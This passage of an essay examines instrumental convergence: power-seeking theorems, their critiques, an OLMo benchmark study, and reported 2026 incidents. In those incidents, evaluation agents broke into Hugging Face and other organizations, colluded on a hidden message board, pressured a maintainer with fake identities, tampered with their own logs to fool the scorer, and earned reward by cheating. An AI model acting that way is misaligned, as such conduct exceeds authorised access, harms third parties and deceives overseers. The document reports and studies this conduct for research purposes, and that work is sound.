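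To test that claim, he imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and picks her desires at random. Each possible world gets a number for how much Sia desires it. These numbers are independent, have the same average and are spread symmetrically around it. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average desirability of the worlds it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. In a one-off decision, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. With $n$ acts available, she chooses each with probability at least $1/2^{n-1}$, provided that her desires can distinguish between different ways of reaching a result.

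Gallow does find three biases. One is toward predictable acts. If the desirability of each world has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected utility of an act has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that act $A$ leads to world $W$. An act with a certain outcome has the full spread $\sigma$, while an act that leads to any of four worlds with equal probability has a spread of $\sigma/2$. When there are several acts, those with a wider spread come out best more often, and also worst more often. Gallow sees no reason to think that gaining resources or better technology generally makes the future more predictable.

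He also finds a bias toward keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and choose between two prizes, or change them, in which case she will certainly take the first prize. If the three possible results are equally likely to be her favorite, she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time. This bias makes agents alike in tending to keep their desires, but it also preserves the differences between one agent's desires and another's.

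The remaining bias is toward acts that lead to more choices, as in the hub. Gallow denies that this amounts to a preference for survival. In his counterexample, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Suppose the game allows up to ten rounds. She can stop before any round or play all ten, so she has 11 plans, and 10 of them begin with roulette. If she is equally likely to adopt any plan, she starts by risking her life 91% of the time. If she plays every round, she has a 16% chance of surviving.

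Gallow's results therefore support the calculation for the hub but not the full list of instrumental values. In ordinary circumstances, an agent plausibly has far more options if it keeps running than if it shuts down, but this is a claim about real situations and does not follow from rationality alone. Power-seeking plans may also be less predictable, and Gallow wrote in a forum discussion that he did not know whether this would outweigh the bias toward having more choices.

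Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, but he finds it reasonable to think that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task. If so, agents trained for the same task could develop similar goals as well as similar means. This convergence would come from the task and would not extend to agents trained for other tasks.

### How much the theorems predict

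Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. He examines how strongly both of Turner's results, and related ones, support the claim that AI may soon threaten human existence. But agents could share a mild preference for keeping options open without endangering anyone, so the theorems could explain some convergence even if they fail to establish an existential risk.

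The theorems are limited on both questions because they give equal weight to every reassignment of rewards, and developers do not choose rewards that way. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* acknowledges that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but adds that they may struggle to find one that avoids harmful power-seeking. Suppose the dead end represents shutting down on request, and every company gives it the highest reward. Eighteen of the 24 reassignments would still favor the hub, but every optimal agent the companies built would shut down. The agents would be alike because their developers wanted the same thing, and they would do the opposite of what the theorem predicts for most rewards.

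The theorem also covers only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. The paper conjectures that its main conclusions extend further. Turner and Tadepalli drop the optimality requirement, but they do not see how to apply their result to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that the claim about power is at least partly true but may have limited use in prediction, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. For example, an agent might choose between two hubs, one leading to ends A and B and the other to C and D. Both hubs offer the same number of options, so agents with random goals would split evenly between them. If one end behind each hub stands for money and the other for political influence, agents that all want power in some broad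 sense might still make different choices.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) applies Turner's warning about trained agents to the theorems. It treats whether the most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable as an open empirical question.

### Pressure that arrives late

Another objection is that agents could go through a long period in which their instrumental reasons have little effect on what they do. An instrumental reason affects an agent's behavior only if the agent can recognize it, can act on it and cares about results that come late enough for the effort to pay off. Bostrom himself says that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognize such reasons, and that an agent without cheap technology may not find it worthwhile to invest in more resources. Turner and Tadepalli wrote in 2022 that agents at the time could not learn the complex series of actions needed to resist their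 designers.

Discounting can remove the shared first step even in the hub example. Reaching an end state through the hub takes one extra step, so a discount rate of $\gamma$ multiplies the value of the three ends behind it by $\gamma$. Let $M$ be the highest of their rewards, and suppose all rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. The hub is better if $\gamma M$ exceeds the dead end's reward, which happens with probability $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[M] = 3\gamma/4$. This probability is 67.5% for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 37.5% for $\gamma = 0.5$. When $\gamma$ is below two-thirds, most reward functions favor the dead end.

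This does not contradict *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Its result for every discount rate requires a stricter symmetry, in which the larger set must contain a copy of each future in the smaller set, with the same timing and destination. The extra step through the hub breaks that symmetry.

Agents that consider only immediate rewards may even converge on self-destruction. Turner and Tadepalli suppose that only one of the five first actions in Montezuma's Revenge keeps the player alive. If each action has its own reward and the agent picks the action with the highest, it dies under four-fifths of the reward assignments. When rewards depend on what the agent sees much later, survival becomes the better choice under most assignments.

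The timing objection makes the prediction conditional on task length and planning ability, since longer tasks and better planning would strengthen the pressure. Weak agents could therefore behave differently from one another, and their more capable successors could become more alike. The differences between weak agents today would then be poor evidence against later convergence. But later pressure would not necessarily remove earlier differences in goals, because an agent capable enough to protect its goals has a reason to keep the ones that training has already given it.

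### What shared means reveal about goals

The more goals that call for an action, the less an observer learns about an agent's goal from seeing the agent take it. In the original hub example, identifying which of the four ends an agent prefers takes two bits of information, and observing its first step provides 0.81 bits on average. With 99 ends behind the hub, identifying the preferred end takes 6.6 bits, and the first step provides only 0.08 on average.

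Instrumental convergence gives no reason to expect human values. Outcome-trained agents might resemble people in protecting themselves and acquiring resources, but Bostrom notes that people often seem to value their own survival for its own sake, while an artificial agent may value it only as a means. Two systems could both preserve themselves and acquire computers even if one had the goal of curing a disease and the other of calculating pi.

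Knowledge can converge in a similar way. Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent able to achieve a wide range of goals requiring several steps must have learned a world model, meaning that it can predict how its environment responds to its actions. Separately trained agents of this kind in the same environment would then share some knowledge of it, much as AlphaZero and human players came to value the chess pieces similarly. They could still pursue different goals, because the knowledge that lets an agent pursue many goals does not determine which one it pursues.

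An agent can also cooperate as a means to another goal. Bostrom describes an agent that promotes human welfare only because this is currently the best way to calculate more decimals of pi. It would stop cooperating as soon as destroying humanity would produce more decimals. An agent that cooperates because it values people could behave identically and earn the same reward throughout training, but the two could act in opposite ways once cooperation no longer served the first agent's goal.

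## Instrumental behavior in reward-trained language models

If training on outcomes pushes agents toward the same means, language models should show more instrumental behavior as they go through more reinforcement learning. The theorems about most reward functions cannot establish whether this happens, because they do not describe particular training runs. The evidence includes a benchmark that scores what models write about imagined situations and a series of incidents in the summer of 2026, when agents entered real computer systems without permission.

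### Seventy-six imagined situations

Yufei He and colleagues built the benchmark InstrumentalEval in 2025. Its 76 tasks cover six kinds of behavior: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replicating, hiding unwanted behavior, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deceiving. In one task, the model organizes a climate conference that influential skeptics might disrupt, and must describe its plans, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice".

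A second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it shows the behavior. The instrumental rate is the share of answers that score at least 0.5, so one answer changes it by about 1.3 percentage points. A high rate means that the model often wrote such reasoning, sometimes after a prompt that invited it, but not that the model has a lasting goal or would act on what it wrote.

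He et al. compared models trained by reinforcement learning with models trained on human preferences to test whether the first group pursues instrumental goals more. Comparing finished models cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because they usually also differ in size, pretraining text and safety training. Following one model through its training removes most of these differences. Preference training also optimizes a kind of score, so neither group represents pure imitation.

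### One model at sixteen points in its training

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B-Think, a version of OLMo 3 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They tested it after supervised fine-tuning, after preference optimization, at 13 points during RLVR and at the end. They gave each checkpoint the same 76 tasks, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

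| Checkpoint | Instrumental rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| Preference optimization | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| RLVR, final | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Alparslan and colleagues conclude that preference optimization and early RLVR raised the rate, and that later RLVR brought it below its starting level. The evidence that RLVR contributed to the rise is weak. The rate had already reached 38.2% before RLVR began, and the nine checkpoints from step 50 to step 450 average 38.0%. Step 200 is higher than its neighbors, at 34.2% and 38.2%, but one of nine noisy measurements could easily be that high by chance. RLVR therefore seems to have left the rate roughly unchanged for 450 steps and then lowered it.

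The fall is better supported. The intervals for the first and last checkpoints overlap slightly, but both versions answered the same tasks, so comparing them task by task is more sensitive. GPT-4o flagged 13 tasks only at the first checkpoint and 3 only at the last. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The paper's two tests also favor a real reduction, although the p-values are 0.015 and 0.03 in its abstract and 0.009 and 0.02 in its body. All four are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the discrepancy does not change the conclusion, but it suggests that the numbers need checking.

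The choice of judge creates more doubt. Alparslan and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the answers GPT-4o had scored, and the two judges agreed on 68.75% of them on average, ranging from 55.3% at step 200 to 88.2% at the end. They describe this agreement as moderate, but it rises almost exactly as GPT-4o's flag rate falls. After supervised fine-tuning, GPT-4o flagged 25.0% of the answers and the judges agreed on 75.0%. At the end, it flagged 11.8% and they agreed on 88.2%. At most checkpoints the two percentages add up to 100%, as they would if Gemini flagged nothing.

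The scores fit this reading. The average gap between the judges' scores equaled GPT-4o's average score at both the first checkpoint (0.303) and the last (0.224). Gemini therefore seems to have scored almost every answer near zero, either because it applied a much stricter standard or because something went wrong with its scoring. If so, the rise and fall depend on GPT-4o's scores alone, and the high agreement at the end shows only that GPT-4o was flagging few answers by then.

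Alparslan and colleagues also capped each answer at 1,024 tokens, which a reasoning model can use up before it reaches a plan. If RLVR taught the model to reason for longer, the cap would cut off more answers at later checkpoints before they contained anything to flag, and the rate would fall even if the model's tendencies stayed the same. They do not discuss the cap as a limitation.

All the RLVR checkpoints of this model come from one training run, so they cannot show whether another seed would follow the same path. In *Why2Speak*, the effects differed in sign across just three seeds. Alparslan and colleagues also tested the first and last checkpoints of a larger model from the same family (32 billion weights), whose rate fell from 35.5% (interval 25.0–46.1%) to 22.4% (13.2–32.9%). This is a useful second case, but the same developer trained both models with the same recipe, and the same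 judge produced the rates.

Even if the fall is real, it is only weak evidence against instrumental convergence because, as Alparslan and colleagues point out, a reward for correct mathematics or code gives a model little reason to acquire resources or protect itself. The result does count against the broader idea that any outcome training makes a model more inclined to seek power. The behavior also does not require outcome training, since the model showed it on a quarter of the tasks after imitation alone.

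A lower rate of flagged answers does not mean less convergence. Two models that independently gave flagged answers 46% of the time would receive the same label on about half of the tasks. At 12%, they would match on 79% of tasks, because both would usually avoid the behavior.

### Seven hundred agents and Hugging Face

The incidents involved longer tasks and real opportunities to gain access. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each agent was a copy of a model working on one task with software tools, and OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's technical report, some got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained credentials for its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

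OpenAI invited outside researchers from METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, to examine the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them, and they warn that some errors probably remain.

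Many of the agents had tasks that they could not complete as intended. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others. The agents were mainly trying to find a way to make the automated scorer pass them. Wijk and colleagues classified the reasons 100 agents had for joining the attack during its busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

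| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent or a division of labor | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An AI model did the classification, and the researchers did not have time to check it in detail. The general pattern is still close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Agents with different tasks sought the same information and access because these would help with almost any task in the set. But the tasks were very similar and shared a scorer, so the pattern provides little evidence about agents with very different goals.

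### What the training rewarded

OpenAI also reviewed the reinforcement learning that had produced the internal model and found that agents had sometimes earned reward by unintended means, which researchers call reward hacking. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it was not supposed to see. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward, so training reinforced this behavior.

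OpenAI found that cheating of this kind became more common over the training runs behind the incident. Attempts to probe systems outside the task also increased over part of one run. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data, became much more common. These findings come from OpenAI's own review, because the METR investigation did not cover how the behavior arose during training.

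This differs from the OLMo result, but in both cases reinforcement learning may simply have strengthened whatever had scored well. OLMo could gain little reward from overreach (actions beyond what its task allows), and its instrumental rate fell. At OpenAI, overreach sometimes earned reward, and it became more common.

Under that explanation, an agent could learn to look for unprotected systems as a habit, without reasoning from a goal to the means of achieving it. In new situations, an agent with only the habit should repeat the forms of overreach that training rewarded, whereas an agent that plans should also find new ones and stop when they no longer help.

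The transcripts contain a lot of explicit planning, and some agents estimated the chance that an action would help their score and weighed it against the risk of failure. But an agent that plans can still depend heavily on its instructions. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, agents could be more than a hundred times less likely to compromise systems outside the task when they ran with the software setup and system prompt of its public products. A tendency that changes this much with a few instructions is not a fixed drive, although such instructions might be less effective under stronger pressure.

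### Six runs at Anthropic and ten at AISI

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity evaluations, where it found three incidents in which its models had hacked into other organizations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Associated Press). Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, counts six affected runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic says the models had received their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring used in its public products.

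In early August, two testing organizations disclosed further cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). One was the UK's AI Security Institute, whose *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a single cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations.

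Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

| Exercise | Runs or agents | Number that overreached |
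|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | Tens of thousands | About 700 joined the attack |
| Anthropic, review of past evaluations | 141,006 | 6 |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| AISI, five other models | 44 | 0 |

The rows are not directly comparable because the tasks, the opportunities and the definition of a case differed. Within the AISI exercise, Mythos 5 overreached in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. Even this comparison is uncertain because the runs were not independent. Some later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI also traces most of the actions to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent, so one unusual run could account for much of the difference between the models.

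### Two developers, similar overreach

The similarity between the incidents is some evidence of convergence. OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models separately, yet agents from both companies took actions outside the scope of their assigned tasks to complete them. None of the three accounts describes an instruction to attack these outside targets. In both the OpenAI and the AISI incidents, agents also left messages where other agents could find them and offered to work together.

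This evidence is weaker than the number of agents makes it look. The seven hundred agents were copies of two models, and they read one another's messages. Among the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined the attack, which shows how similarly copies of the same model act once they are in contact. The incidents involved only a handful of separately trained models, from two developers.

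The companies also tested their models under similar conditions. All the incidents occurred in cybersecurity evaluations that lacked some of the usual safeguards and where the task was to break into something. An agent that overreaches in such an evaluation is likely to do so by hacking, whatever made it overreach. Some of AISI's prompts contained errors that made the task seem impossible to solve within its limits, and many ExploitGym tasks had no intended solution. But seemingly impossible tasks cannot explain every case, since AISI found that agents sometimes overreached even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

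Shared text is another possible cause. People have written a great deal about breaking into computers, cheating on tests and persuading others to lower their guard, so a text-trained model has many examples to draw on. Agents can also behave alike because they read the same text while they work. Many of the ExploitGym agents had read the paper that introduced the benchmark, and concluded from it that the scorer would inspect their records to check how they had obtained an answer. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not set up this check, so the paper, rather than any demand of the task, led the agents to spend days trying to defeat it.

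Instrumental convergence predicts a common tendency, not equal frequencies, so the different rates do not refute it. Models may differ in how well they spot an opportunity and in how strongly their safety training restrains them. But the rates limit how much the tendency can predict. In Anthropic's review, models almost never gained unauthorized access to another organization, even though the review counted only runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Either such access would have been useful in few of those runs, or other influences usually outweighed the incentive to seek it.

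### How human the behavior was

Much of the agents' behavior in these incidents was recognizably human, although instrumental convergence need not make outcome-trained systems humanlike. Agents divided up work, apologized for false alarms and pressed one another to keep promises. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied considered tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, as a student who had copied might hide the evidence from a teacher.

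Other behavior matches neither what a typical person would do nor the usual list of instrumental goals. Some agents risked or ended their own runs to test an idea for the rest of the group. Omohundro's argument about the chess robot suggests that an agent would protect its ability to finish its task. Bostrom's version allows for exceptions, because an agent that values survival only as a means to its goals has no reason to survive once survival stops serving them. Many of the agents that volunteered thought they had already lost their chance of a passing score, and recruiters looked for agents with little time left.

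This still does not explain why those agents helped the others, since the benchmark scored each agent separately. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and believes this training generalized to improvised channels. The agents may also have been imitating human loyalty. The copies did not all make the same choice. One agent prepared an experiment for the group, then deleted it shortly before submitting its work because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

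The speed and near-unanimity of the collaboration look less human. Within six hours of the first message on the main board, 76 agents had posted nearly 2,000 messages. Agents generally recognized that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. A group of several hundred people would probably have contained more dissenters. This difference may be due more to the agents being copies of one model than to their pursuit of a reward.

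### Separating reward from text

The effects of instrumental pressure and shared text are hard to tell apart because people also act for instrumental reasons. They seek money, information and access because these help with many goals, and they write about how they got them. A model that seeks the same things could have learned to do so from its reward or by imitating what people wrote.

An experiment could vary the two causes separately. Researchers would prepare two versions of a corpus, one complete and one without descriptions of hacking, cheating and power-seeking, and pretrain several models on each from different seeds. They would then train the models with reinforcement learning in a simulated environment where agents can always gain extra access. This access would help agents earn more reward in only one of two sets of tasks. The table shows what each explanation predicts in its simplest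 form.

| Pretraining text | Extra access raises reward | If text is the cause | If instrumental pressure is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Yes | Common | Common |
| Complete | No | Common | Rare |
| Filtered | Yes | Rare | Common |
| Filtered | No | Rare | Rare |

The 2026 incidents belong in the first row, where the two explanations make the same prediction. The OLMo study comes closest to the second row. Its low final rate favors instrumental pressure over text, but only weakly, given the doubts about the judge and the cap on answer length. The third row would be the most informative. If models from different seeds sought the same kinds of access despite the filtered text, shared descriptions of that behavior could not be the main reason. Testing those models in new environments would show whether they had learned a habit or could work out which resources were useful.

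METR has proposed a similar method for investigating incidents. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants researchers to be able to remove parts of the training data and observe how a model's behavior changes. Repeating pretraining would be very expensive for the largest models, so researchers would probably have to start with smaller ones, which may plan too poorly for instrumental pressure to affect them much.

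Filtering would also be imperfect, because histories, novels and business advice all describe people who gain power to reach their goals. A model trained on filtered text might rarely overreach at first and so take longer to learn to do it, so researchers would need to train long enough to tell whether overreach rises late or never rises. Agents trained from random weights in the same simulated environment would not have learned from any leftover text, but they could attempt only much simpler tasks.
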